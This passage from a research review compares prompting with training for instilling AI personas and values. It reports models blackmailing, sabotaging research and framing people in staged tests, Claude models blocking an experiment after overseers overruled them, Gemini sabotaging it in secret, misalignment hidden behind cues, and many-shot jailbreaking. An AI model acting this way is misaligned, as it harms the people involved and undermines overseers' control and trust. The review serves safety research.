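Telling a model to drop the act is an imperfect way to compare prompted and trained personas, because only the prompted model then has two conflicting instructions. It can reasonably conclude that its real self is the ordinary assistant, not the persona in its system prompt. The trained model has no earlier instruction to set aside. If it answers in character when told to be itself, training has changed its default, but it may not have resisted anything. The difference still matters in practice, since a user could undo the prompted persona with one sentence.

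A second test measured whether the trained persona held when the conversation already contained a reply from the ordinary assistant. The original model, without any persona training, wrote the first reply. The user then asked to hear more, and a trained version wrote the second reply.

| Classifier score (F1) on the second reply | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation alone | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
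| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Introspection clearly helped the persona persist, but it's less clear why. The gain could have come from the large amount of added training, or from the practice at staying in character that the ten-turn conversations provided, rather than from self-reflection itself. Maiya and colleagues call for experiments that vary the amount and source of this data. The test also included no prompted personas, so it compares two kinds of training rather than training with prompting.

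Training affected more than the traits the statements described. The researchers had each model choose between pairs of traits from a list of about 150, and ranked the traits by how often it chose them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving persona. The statements described only what the persona should be like, but the models also became less inclined to choose opposing traits, which a habit of copying certain phrases would not obviously explain.

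However, these results are mostly about style. The classifier sorts replies by how they sound, so a model could give dangerous advice in a caring tone and still pass. All three models are small by current standards. The average scores also include the malicious persona, which went through the same training as the others, and the method makes a persona last whether or not it is a good one.

### Beliefs learned from short reactions

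*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested a trait closer to an outlook than to a manner of speaking. It started from Aaron Beck's cognitive model, a theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy, which holds that a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes a person's immediate reactions, what they notice, how they explain events and whether they try.

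The researchers trained ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion weights, on about 340 short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. All the reactions in a training set expressed the same belief. The six beliefs tested were that the speaker was worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each. The models then chose between six replies to each of 60 situations, one reply for each belief. These situations covered things the training examples had not, such as coping and explaining why something happened. A model choosing at random would pick the trained belief 16.7% of the time. Training raised how often the models chose it by 14 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model.

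Prompting did nearly as well, with the best of five prompts raising the share by 7 to 21 points. The prompts were a one-sentence statement of the belief, a longer description of a person who held it, and that description with 8, 16 or 32 of the training examples. The comparison somewhat favoured prompting, because Wu and colleagues picked the best prompt for each model after seeing the results, and the descriptions mentioned some of the patterns that the test measured.

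An exploratory analysis found a larger difference between trained and prompted beliefs. The researchers tested whether the models were only choosing replies that resembled the text they had been given, by controlling for each reply's similarity in meaning to the training text. The effect of a trained belief remained, but the effect of describing the belief in a prompt fell from 0.28 to 0.02 on their scale. The trained models had apparently learned something more general than a preference for familiar content.

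The trained beliefs also persisted when the model's role changed. During training, the system prompt had told the model that it was an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. With a standard assistant prompt or no system prompt, the shift in beliefs was still 44% to 88% as large. The researchers didn't test the prompted beliefs in other roles, so this isn't good evidence that training holds better than prompting.

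Training and prompting both changed behaviour too. Models trained to react as if they were incapable chose "I don't know" roughly three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief, even on questions that both groups could answer correctly. Prompting reproduced 14 of 16 effects of this kind. The other two, both in one Qwen model, appeared only with training.

It is unclear how deeply the training instilled the belief. The researchers took the score a Llama model gave each reply after a neutral request and subtracted it from the reply's score in the actual situation. With this correction, the shift fell to about 6 points and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. Much of what the model had learned was therefore a preference for certain sentences, whatever the situation. The researchers also didn't test whether a belief survives a long conversation or evidence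 against it. The beliefs had little bearing on safety, since the models tested on harmful requests refused at least 94% of them in every condition.

### When a prompt does more than training

Training doesn't always have a larger effect than prompting. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tried to make eight models express 15 values, including honesty, empathy and, for comparison, deception. For each value, they searched existing datasets for pairs of replies in which only one expressed the value, and trained the model to prefer that reply. They also tried a system prompt asking for the value, and both methods together. The models then wrote about political topics, and another model identified the values in each text.

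| Texts expressing the intended value | Neither | Prompt | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, base model | 1.4% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1, after post-training | 2.8% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| OLMo 2, after post-training | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |
| Mistral, after post-training | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |

In the models that had already been through post-training, the prompt produced almost all of the gain. In the base model, the prompt alone had no effect and training alone added about 7 points, but the two together added 26. The extra training may have taught the base model to act on instructions, which the other models could already do. If so, the training made it more dependent on a prompt.

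These figures don't contradict Maiya's results, because Arora and colleagues measured how often a value appeared and didn't try to suppress it. A trained value could appear less often than a prompted one and still persist better when challenged. The training data also differed. Maiya and colleagues produced thousands of examples of one character, whereas Arora and colleagues sorted old data collected for other purposes. "Trained" covers everything from a light adjustment to a thorough change of character, so there is no general answer to whether training beats prompting.

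Inducing one value also affected others. With both methods in use, inducing honesty or empathy made the models refuse more harmful requests. Inducing creativity made them refuse fewer, and had a larger effect than inducing violence or deception.

### Using a prompt to keep a trait from spreading

Leaving the prompt in during training was a mistake for the maths model because it tied the skill to the prompt. Inoculation prompting deliberately ties a trait the developer doesn't want to a prompt in the same way. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add to the training examples an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then remove the instruction when people use the model.

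In the simplest experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English if that instruction was absent, though still often in capitals.

The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the trait unsurprising, so there is less for training to change. For a single token, training raises the token's score in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model already gives it. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish opening token from 1% to 95%, 1 − P falls from 0.99 to 0.05, so training raises the score only about a twentieth as much.

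Several of Tan's checks fit this account. Instructions that described the trait worked, but a similar-looking one that didn't mention the trait didn't. In another experiment, the researchers first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. Telling the model it was Bob then inoculated it against speaking Spanish. A matching experiment with Alice, who writes in capitals, worked less well.

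The more important use is to reduce the broad misalignment that can follow from training on insecure code. Marks and colleagues propose that such code makes a malicious character more probable. If so, an instruction that openly asks for malice offers another explanation for the code. Tan and colleagues added such an instruction to the training data and found that GPT-4.1 still learned to write insecure code but rarely gave malicious answers to unrelated questions.

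### Whether inoculation removes the trait or ties it to a cue

There are two ways to read this success. The model may never have learned the broader trait, because the instruction already accounted for the training examples. Or it may have learned the trait and also learned to show it only when something like the instruction is present. Both readings predict good behaviour when the instruction is gone. To tell them apart, a tester can bring back a cue q and compare the inoculated model with the same model before the harmful training:

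P(misaligned | x, q; w_after) − P(misaligned | x, q; w_before)

If training never taught the trait, this difference should be about zero for every cue. If training tied the trait to a cue, the difference should be positive for that cue and probably for others like it.

Comparing the two models is necessary because the cue itself may ask for bad behaviour. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) inoculated Qwen models against five kinds of harmful training data. In the smaller of two model sizes, 1.2% of answers were misaligned with an empty system prompt and 48.1% with the instruction used in training. That instruction told the model to be malicious, and a model that had never seen the harmful data might also have obeyed it, so the increase doesn't by itself show that hidden malice had returned.

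Harmless cues are better evidence, and they favour the second reading. Tan and colleagues had found that a system prompt about writing *secure* code could bring back misaligned answers, and they suggested that inoculation might confine a trait to certain contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) confirmed this on three harmful datasets in *Conditional misalignment*. Inoculation removed the misalignment on standard tests, but the misalignment returned with harmless prompts that resembled the training instruction in form, including some with the opposite meaning.

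*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) compares a model before and after fine-tuning on risky advice. The researchers used an invented token as the cue, hoping that ordinary language would not trigger it. Before the fine-tuning, prompts that hinted at the cue made no difference, and misalignment stayed between 0% and 2%. Afterwards, every one of those prompts increased misalignment, so the fine-tuning must have created the link between the prompts and the misalignment.

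Kwon and colleagues found that the model's internal state predicted misaligned answers better than the wording of the prompt did. They measured this state just before the model began to answer and compared it with the average state during the inoculated training. The closer the two were, the more misaligned the answers tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in the smaller model, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts of the prompts. The correlation doesn't establish that the internal state causes the behaviour, but the measure could help testers find dangerous prompts that look harmless.

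Other remedies can still leave misalignment that certain prompts bring out. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25% when the prompt shared some formatting with the coding examples. Misalignment with such cues also remained after later training on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations.

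Inoculation can still help. Dubiński and colleagues point out that it can reduce misalignment even when a cue is present, and that a bad trait confined to unusual contexts does less harm than one that appears everywhere. In their tests, less misalignment remained when the model trained on its own outputs or when the examples included written reasoning, though neither condition eliminated it. Both conditions probably hold in the reinforcement learning where Anthropic has used inoculation.

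An inoculated model behaves badly only with a cue, just as a model that needs safety reminders behaves well only with one. This behaviour alone doesn't justify calling the first model's malice real but hidden and the second model's decency superficial. If malice that needs a cue counts as something the model has learned, then so does decency that needs one. The harm that malice could do can justify more caution, but it isn't evidence that malice is the deeper trait.

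## Whether teaching the reasons makes reminders unnecessary

Training examples rarely show why a reply is good, so some developers now try to teach models the reasons as well. If a model understood why it should not reveal a patient's diagnosis, it could work out that it should not hint at the diagnosis either, and the operator would not need to add a rule about hints.

### The aim of Claude's constitution

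Anthropic's earlier constitution for Claude was a list of separate principles. The new one, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is more than eighty pages long and gives reasons for most of its guidance. When Anthropic published it in January 2026, the company wrote that models need to understand why Anthropic wants them to behave in certain ways.

In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues hope that Claude will treat its values as its own, "rather than seeing them as external constraints imposed upon it". They expect imposed values to be brittle, because an agent can drop them under pressure or find excuses to ignore them. They expect values that the agent has examined and endorsed to be steadier. This is plausible for people, but the constitution offers no evidence that it holds for models.

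Teaching the reasons for a rule could also change how a model generalizes from it. Suppose a developer trains Claude to recommend professional help whenever someone raises an emotional topic, even when that doesn't serve the person. Askell and colleagues worry that Claude would learn the broader lesson that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. The persona selection model predicts the same thing, because the examples fit a self-protective character better than a caring one. Explaining the rule could make the caring character fit better.

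Relying on reasons is also risky, since a model that behaves well because it accepts an argument might stop if somebody persuades it that the argument is wrong. Askell and colleagues therefore keep a few absolute rules, and they do not want Claude's support for human oversight to depend on whether Claude accepts their reasons for it.

Even if teaching the reasons worked perfectly, models would still need reminders that supply new facts. It could at most replace reminders that state a rule or give a motive, and perhaps some that correct a lapse of attention.

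### Good behaviour with and without reasons

Anthropic tested the idea on the kind of misconduct that Lynch and colleagues had found in Claude Opus 4, such as blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem mainly to a gap in safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of ordinary chat. They think that when the model worked as an agent with tools, it fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, including the villains of science fiction.

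Most of the experiments fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 and then measured how often it misbehaved in three staged scenarios, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before the new training, it misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

The researchers first tried training on scenarios much like the tests. They had Claude generate the scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the harmful option. Training on these transcripts reduced misconduct only to 15%.

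The researchers then produced new replies to these scenarios with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception. They deleted the instructions before training, which is a form of context distillation. The assistant behaved well in the transcripts produced with and without the instructions, but it discussed the ethics of its situation more often with them. Training on the best version reduced misconduct to about 3%.

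| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the tests | about 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. Claude discusses the risks but leaves the choice of a threshold to the people responsible for the grid. Nobody threatens to shut Claude down, and it has no tools it could use to do harm. Yet training on 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well as training on 85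 million tokens of scenarios built to resemble the tests.

The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misconduct. A model trained on scenarios like the tests can pass them without a reminder and still behave little better elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

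It is less certain that the *reasons* caused the improvement. Claude produced the advice data by drafting each reply and then rewriting it to fit the constitution better. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the rewriting, misconduct was 19%, barely lower than with no training. The rewriting may have improved the explanations, but it could also have changed the advice itself, its tone or how much it deferred to human judgement. A cleaner experiment would keep the advice and the length of each reply the same and change only the explanation. Kutasov and colleagues say it is their impression that teaching principles works better, and that level of confidence seems about right.

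They also tried something close to the reverse of inoculation prompting. During training, they placed an instruction to stop at nothing before well-behaved replies, and this reduced misconduct further. The same 1 − P rule may explain why. If the ruthless instruction lowers P, the probability of a good opening, from 80% to 20%, then 1 − P rises from 20% to 80% and training has four times as strong an effect. The model also gets practice at behaving well when the context encourages misconduct.

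### Documents and stories

The same researchers also tried teaching the constitution before the model learned to be an assistant. They had Claude write documents about the constitution that resembled ordinary internet text, such as blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts. Other documents were stories about AIs behaving admirably. The researchers trained a base model on both kinds and then fine-tuned it on a general set of conversations.

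Training on a large, well-constructed set of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated what the AI was thinking, how it handled self-criticism and why it acted as it did. They were not about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the emphasis on healthy psychology mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

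Kutasov and colleagues think the models learned to act on the constitution and not merely recite it, because the models that recalled more of it also gave better answers to open questions and used blackmail less often. But larger sets of documents improved both recall and behaviour, so the correlation doesn't show that knowing the constitution changed what the models did.

In June 2026, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind described adapting these methods to Gemini 3 Flash. The team's early models, trained on documents, got better at listing the traits it wanted but did not reliably show them in conversation. Later versions did better. Fine-tuning on conversations improved results on all four of the team's safety tests, and training on documents improved results on most of them.

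A model could also copy an accidental pattern in the conversations. Early on, the DeepMind team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a question was unclear. Each example was sensible, but there were so many that the model learned to ask without learning when asking was useful, and it started asking for clarification of "What is 1+1?".

Later reinforcement learning could undo what the documents taught. To test this, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had trained on constitutional documents, and then trained all four with reinforcement learning on tasks that targeted harmlessness. Those three kept their advantage over the fourth. This is encouraging, but the rewards favoured the same behaviour as the documents. The researchers do not claim that the documents would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks rewarded cheating.

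More varied training contexts also helped. In a separate experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to ordinary chat tasks for reinforcement learning. The tools were useless for the tasks, and the user's request stayed the same, but the model still improved somewhat faster on the staged scenarios. Some of the original failure may therefore have come from training in too narrow a range of contexts.

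### Claude's name and Claude's opinions

Two findings by Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model can learn Claude's values without fully adopting them. In one, they tested Claude Sonnet 4 on a scenario about sabotaging cancer research and changed the name of the AI in it. The model misbehaved significantly more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude, though it misbehaved fairly often as Claude too.

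A name contains no instruction, so it is not a reminder in the sense used here, but it had a similar effect. This is easy to explain if values belong to roles, since safety training had shaped a character called Claude, and another name made a different character more likely. However, Sonnet 4 came before the new training methods, so the result shows the gap they were meant to close but not how much of it remains.

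The other finding is that models trained on the constitution answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think". Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the models did not fully identify with Claude. Adding conversations in which the assistant answered in line with the constitution did not remove the difference, and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed it.

A student can describe what a religion teaches without believing it, and these models may have learned about Claude in a similar way. But the difference could also come from how assistants talk about themselves. In Pourdavood's survey, Claude Sonnet 4 often replied that it had no personal beliefs, and a model with that habit might describe Claude's opinions more willingly than its own. Comparing how the model behaves when addressed as Claude and as "you" would be more informative than comparing its stated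 opinions.

### The same examples with different explanations

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of explanations more cleanly in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on documents discussing a model spec, which is a document like Claude's constitution, then fine-tuned them on examples of the behaviour the spec described. The first step, midtraining, comes between pretraining and fine-tuning.

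The examples in their simplest experiment showed an assistant expressing preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable things, because they favour American things, or for no further reason. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained a separate copy of a Llama model with 8 billion weights on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same examples.

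After fine-tuning, the first model preferred more affordable options in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The fine-tuning data was the same for both, so the difference must have come from the documents.

We can write this as a comparison between two values, v₁ and v₂, given the documents M and the examples D:

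P(v₁ | M, D) / P(v₂ | M, D) = [P(v₁ | M) / P(v₂ | M)] × [P(D | v₁) / P(D | v₂)]

If both values explain the cheese preferences equally well, the last factor is 1 and the documents determine which value is favoured. This is a simplification, since training does not explicitly calculate this. The documents also had a weaker effect without the cheese examples, so the examples must have done more than leave the balance between the two values unchanged.

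Li and colleagues then used the method on agentic misalignment tests. Their spec explained why fear of being replaced can distort judgement and why an AI should distrust the thought that its goals justify harmful means. The fine-tuning examples were conversations with one question and one answer. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies without the documents, on conversations that included written reasoning.

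| Average misconduct | Qwen 2.5 (32B) | Qwen 3 (32B) |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to these last figures. With the documents, the models also needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to reach a given result. But with up to 80,000 conversations, Qwen 3 did about as well from written reasoning alone. Both methods brought misconduct close to zero, so the tests were too easy to show whether the documents still added anything.

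### Explained rules and longer rules

A long explanation gives a model more text about a rule as well as a reason for it. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another added the values and motives behind them, and the last instead added detailed subrules until it was as long as the explained version. They used the same amount of training data for each.

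Adding reasons to the bare rules reduced misconduct, and so did adding more detail. The more detailed rules also helped in situations unlike the training conversations, which counts against the view that only reasons generalize.

The explanations had a clearer advantage against one kind of bad reasoning, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm. Qwen 2.5 did this in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen 3 the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. This partly supports Askell and colleagues' expectation that an agent can rationalize away rules it does not understand. A model might also reinterpret an operator's reminder that repeats a bare rule, though Li and colleagues did not test reminders.

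### Whether the values must be part of an identity

Claude's constitution explains its values and also presents them as part of who the model is. In *Beyond Creed*, Zhang (2026) tried to separate identity from the rest of the safety content. Zhang wrote the same core safety commitments in different forms, had another model produce 130 training examples from each, and fine-tuned three models with 4 to 8 billion weights on the examples.

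One form was a plain list of rules. Another was a creed in which the assistant followed the teachings of an invented saint. A variant kept the creed but replaced some harmless questions with exercises in which the model described its nature and reaffirmed its commitments. The last kept much of the creed's rationale but removed the religion and the talk of identity.

| Training form | Average refusal of harmful requests | Gain over the original models, in points |
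|---|---|---|
| No added training | 56.0% | – |
| Plain rules | 59.4% | +3.3 |
| Creed | 62.7% | +6.7 |
| Creed with identity exercises | 60.4% | +4.4 |
| No identity language | 75.1% | +19.1 |

The version without identity language did best in all three models. Identity exercises gave no overall benefit beyond the creed, and they lowered refusals in two of the models. So a model can refuse more harmful requests without describing safety as part of its identity, at least after this small amount of training.

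The result is weaker evidence against Anthropic's approach than it may seem. An invented religion is a strange identity for an assistant, and Claude's constitution is very different. The winning examples were also shorter and more direct, which could explain much of their advantage. Zhang measured only refusals, which are a poor measure of whether a model understands a reason. The models may also have refused more harmless requests. Their general knowledge scores stayed about the same, but those tests contain no harmless requests that sound dangerous.

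### When later training disagrees

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge to teaching values through documents. They invented a world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained one group of models on documents about AIs that followed a charter for sharing out work fairly, and another on documents about AIs that minimized cost. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice.

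When the motives later conflicted, the models mostly followed their documents. A model trained on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter obeyed it 90% of the time. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured cost over the charter, the rate fell to 13%.

This is less fragile than it sounds, because the other 98% of the examples fitted both motives equally well and so gave no evidence about which to adopt. Every example that could distinguish the motives favoured cost. Suppose the documents leave the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of the charter. Suppose also that, when the motives conflict, a cost-minded AI would make the cheaper choice 95% of the time and a charter-minded one would make it 5% of the time, by mistake. Each conflicting example then multiplies the odds in favour of cost by 19. After two, the odds are 361 to 9 in favour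 of cost, so even an ideal reasoner would abandon the charter long before the 164th such example.

Baines and colleagues also report a result that is harder to explain in this way. They fine-tuned with 10% of examples favouring the charter, 10% favouring cost and the rest fitting both. The conflicting examples should roughly have cancelled out, leaving the documents to determine the model's motive. But whichever motive the model had learned from the documents still weakened.

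The models could also keep talking about values they no longer followed. After the 2% of conflicting examples, the charter model discussed and endorsed the charter in ordinary conversation about as often as before, so only asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents could teach rules that the fine-tuning examples never showed. The charter had seven clauses, and the examples covered five. Documents raised obedience to the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a Gemma model. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced documents that showed AIs obeying those two clauses with general descriptions. This weakens the case that an explanation can cover situations nobody has demonstrated. However, the clauses were mostly procedures for ranking crews, and a model cannot easily derive a procedure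 from a general concern for fairness.

Reinforcement learning gave worse results here than in Anthropic's experiment. When a Gemma model answered without written reasoning, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after ordinary fine-tuning but by only about 8 after reinforcement learning. When it reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter but still made the cheaper choice.

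OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) also reports mostly negative results. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of fiction and articles about AIs choosing well, and another copy on similar texts about AIs choosing badly. Both copies then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning. They still differed on questions closely related to the documents, but their average scores on realistic agent tasks were about the same. On one test of concern for human wellbeing, the copy trained on texts about AIs choosing badly did better.

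These documents described good and bad choices in fictional scenarios and did not explain a spec, and OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. The contrast with Anthropic's results may therefore depend on the training that followed the documents. Anthropic's rewards supported the values in the documents, while OpenAI rewarded unrelated skills and Baines and colleagues used rewards that favoured neither motive. Perhaps documents help later training teach a value but do little on their own to preserve it. Nobody has yet tested this by giving the same model the same documents and changing only the rewards.

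### New scenarios and unnoticed conduct

Much of the favourable evidence comes from Anthropic, which chose the training data and designed many of the tests, and Li and colleagues' work came from Anthropic's fellowship programme. The DeepMind results are a useful outside check, and Baines and colleagues also found that documents can steer what a model learns from ambiguous examples. But the main experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* averaged results across only three scenarios, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in other scenarios.

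A later search found other problems. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed models in a fictional AI laboratory where a planned experiment would remove a model's ability to report on its own states. The model had already objected, and the project's leader had overruled it. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, Opus 4.5 in 8, Opus 4.8 in 5 and Opus 4.7 in 2. In every case, the models told the team what they had done.

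This is much better than secret sabotage, which Gemini 3.1 Pro committed in 11 of 20 runs. But under the constitution, Claude should voice disagreement without undermining legitimate oversight. A model that has learned to act on ethical reasons may sometimes act on them when its developer would prefer it only object. There is no evidence that Anthropic's training caused these interventions, since models from other companies made them too. Lynch and colleagues also developed the scenario partly by testing it on Opus 4.5, so the rates don't indicate how often such behaviour would occur in normal use.

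Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, raise an objection that adding more scenarios would not resolve. They imagine an AI negotiating by email that must keep certain messages confidential. One version never discloses them, and another discloses them only when doing so would close the deal and nobody would notice. If training is based only on conduct that somebody notices, both versions look the same. Baum and colleagues mainly have reinforcement learning in mind, but they think training on documents that explain norms has the same gap, because the data contain nothing about the model's unnoticed conduct.

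Documents can describe how an AI should act when nobody is watching, and the constitution calls for Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being observed. Such descriptions could make consistent behaviour more likely, but they cannot confirm that training produced it, since a model that behaves well in a test may have recognized the test. Baum and colleagues are right about that limit, though it applies equally to rules taught without reasons.

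None of these studies measured whether explanations make a model less dependent on reminders. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's released models. The company has used these methods on its production models since Opus 4.5 and calls them standard, so Fable 5.1 was probably trained this way too. Opus 4.7 avoided blackmail with or without a reminder, but Fable 5.1 still did much worse in long conversations about self-harm without its system prompt. Missing clinical knowledge may explain part of that gap. A developer could test the effect of explanations directly by training one copy of a model on bare rules and another on explained rules, then comparing how much the same reminder improves each.

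## What many examples and long conversations do to safety behaviour

Claude Fable 5.1 did much worse in whole conversations than on single requests. A growing context can weaken safe behaviour in two ways. It may contain many examples of an assistant behaving badly, which the model then imitates. It may also put thousands of words between the instructions at the top and the reply. Real conversations often combine the two, because each bad reply becomes an example for the next.

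### Hundreds of bad examples

Models can learn from examples in their context without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a model shown a few English words paired with their French translations will translate the next English word, even if nobody has asked it to. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested this with examples of an assistant giving harmful replies. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, a model from 2023, but 256 consistently led it to give harmful replies.

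Between those points the change was regular. Averaged over requests, it followed a power law:

−log P(harmful reply | n examples) = C · n^(−α) + K

Here C reflects how improbable the harmful reply is at the start, α reflects how quickly examples make it more probable, and K sets a limit that no number of examples can overcome. In a hypothetical case with C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0, a hundred examples raise the probability to about 37%. If training doubles C to 20, it takes 400 examples to reach 37%. If training instead leaves C at 10 and lowers α to 0.1, the probability after a hundred examples is only about 0.2%, and reaching 37% would take ten billion.

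A developer would therefore much rather lower α than raise C. Anil and colleagues found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised C and left α roughly unchanged. The same happened when they trained models on conversations in which a good reply followed up to ten bad examples. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, describes the effect of such training as a delay.

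Performance on harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, followed the same kind of curve. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also needed fewer bad examples than smaller ones, probably because they were better at learning from examples of any kind. This makes the problem hard to fix without weakening the model's useful ability to learn from examples.

### Odds that double with each example

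Bayesian reasoning gives a simple account of these results. Suppose a model could be writing as either a safe or an unsafe character, and that training has set the odds of the unsafe one at 1 to 999. Suppose also that each bad example is twice as probable if the unsafe character is writing. Each example then doubles the odds. After five examples they are 32 to 999, and after ten they are 1,024 to 999, or about even. In general,

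odds after n examples = starting odds × λⁿ

where λ is the factor by which each example multiplies the odds. Training could make the model safer by changing either the starting odds or λ, with very different results.

| Starting odds of the unsafe character | λ | Chance of it after 5 examples | After 10 | After 20 | Examples needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 999 | 2 | 3.1% | 50.6% | 99.9% | 10 |
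| 1 to 999,999 | 2 | 0.003% | 0.1% | 51.2% | 20 |
| 1 to 999 | 1.1 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 73 |

Making the starting odds a thousand times better lets the model withstand only ten more bad examples, while reducing λ from 2 to 1.1 adds 63. But a test with no bad examples in the context would rank the model in the middle row far above the other two and show no difference between those two.

This complicates the earlier idea that a model's values are deeper if its training leaves higher odds on a careful character. Those odds determine how the model behaves when the context contains little evidence either way. How far its behaviour shifts as evidence accumulates also depends on λ, so a model can look very safe in short tests and still be easy to shift.

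Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tried to find out which of these quantities training changes. They derived a curve for an ideal Bayesian learner that has to work out which of several tasks its examples come from:

P(next example | n examples) = Σₘ ρₘ pₘⁿ⁺¹ / Σₘ ρₘ pₘⁿ

where ρₘ is the starting probability of task m and pₘ is the probability that task m would produce such an example. In small models trained on artificial data, modest fine-tuning sharply changed the starting probabilities but not what the model knew about each task. When they compared the base and post-trained versions of a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights, they concluded that post-training had made harmful behaviour less probable at the start but no harder to bring back with examples.

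*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies a similar account to personas. As the number of examples grows, the model's adoption of a persona follows an S-shaped curve, changing little at first and then rapidly. The invented model in the table's top row also follows this pattern, rising from 3% after five examples to 97% after fifteen. Steering, which changes the model's internal state directly, acts like a change in the starting odds and shifts the whole curve.

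### Training a model to discount bad examples

A year after Anil's results, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, managed to change the slope. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on about 4,000 examples, including ordinary conversations and conversations in which the assistant replied properly after a long run of bad replies. Afterwards, bad examples in the context had much less effect, and on some sets of requests they had none. The model almost never gave harmful replies, even with 48 bad examples. It also refused fewer harmless requests and could still learn from harmless examples.

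The two studies may disagree because only Anil and colleagues tested with more bad examples than they used in training. They trained on conversations with up to ten bad examples and tested with up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery used as many in training as in their tests, so they didn't check whether the improvement extends to much longer contexts. For one set of requests, they estimated that the retrained model would begin to fail at about 256 examples, which is about four times as much text as its context could hold.

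Still, the result counts against treating a fixed slope as a basic fact about language models. It also makes sense in Bayesian terms, because a transcript someone else supplied is good evidence of what that person wants but weak evidence of how the assistant behaves. A model that took this into account would have a λ close to 1 for such transcripts, while still learning from French translations as usual.

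These measurements come from models released in 2023 and 2024 and shouldn't be applied to the much more capable models of late 2026. Anthropic had added protections to its products by the time it published the original findings.

### A warning against two hundred examples

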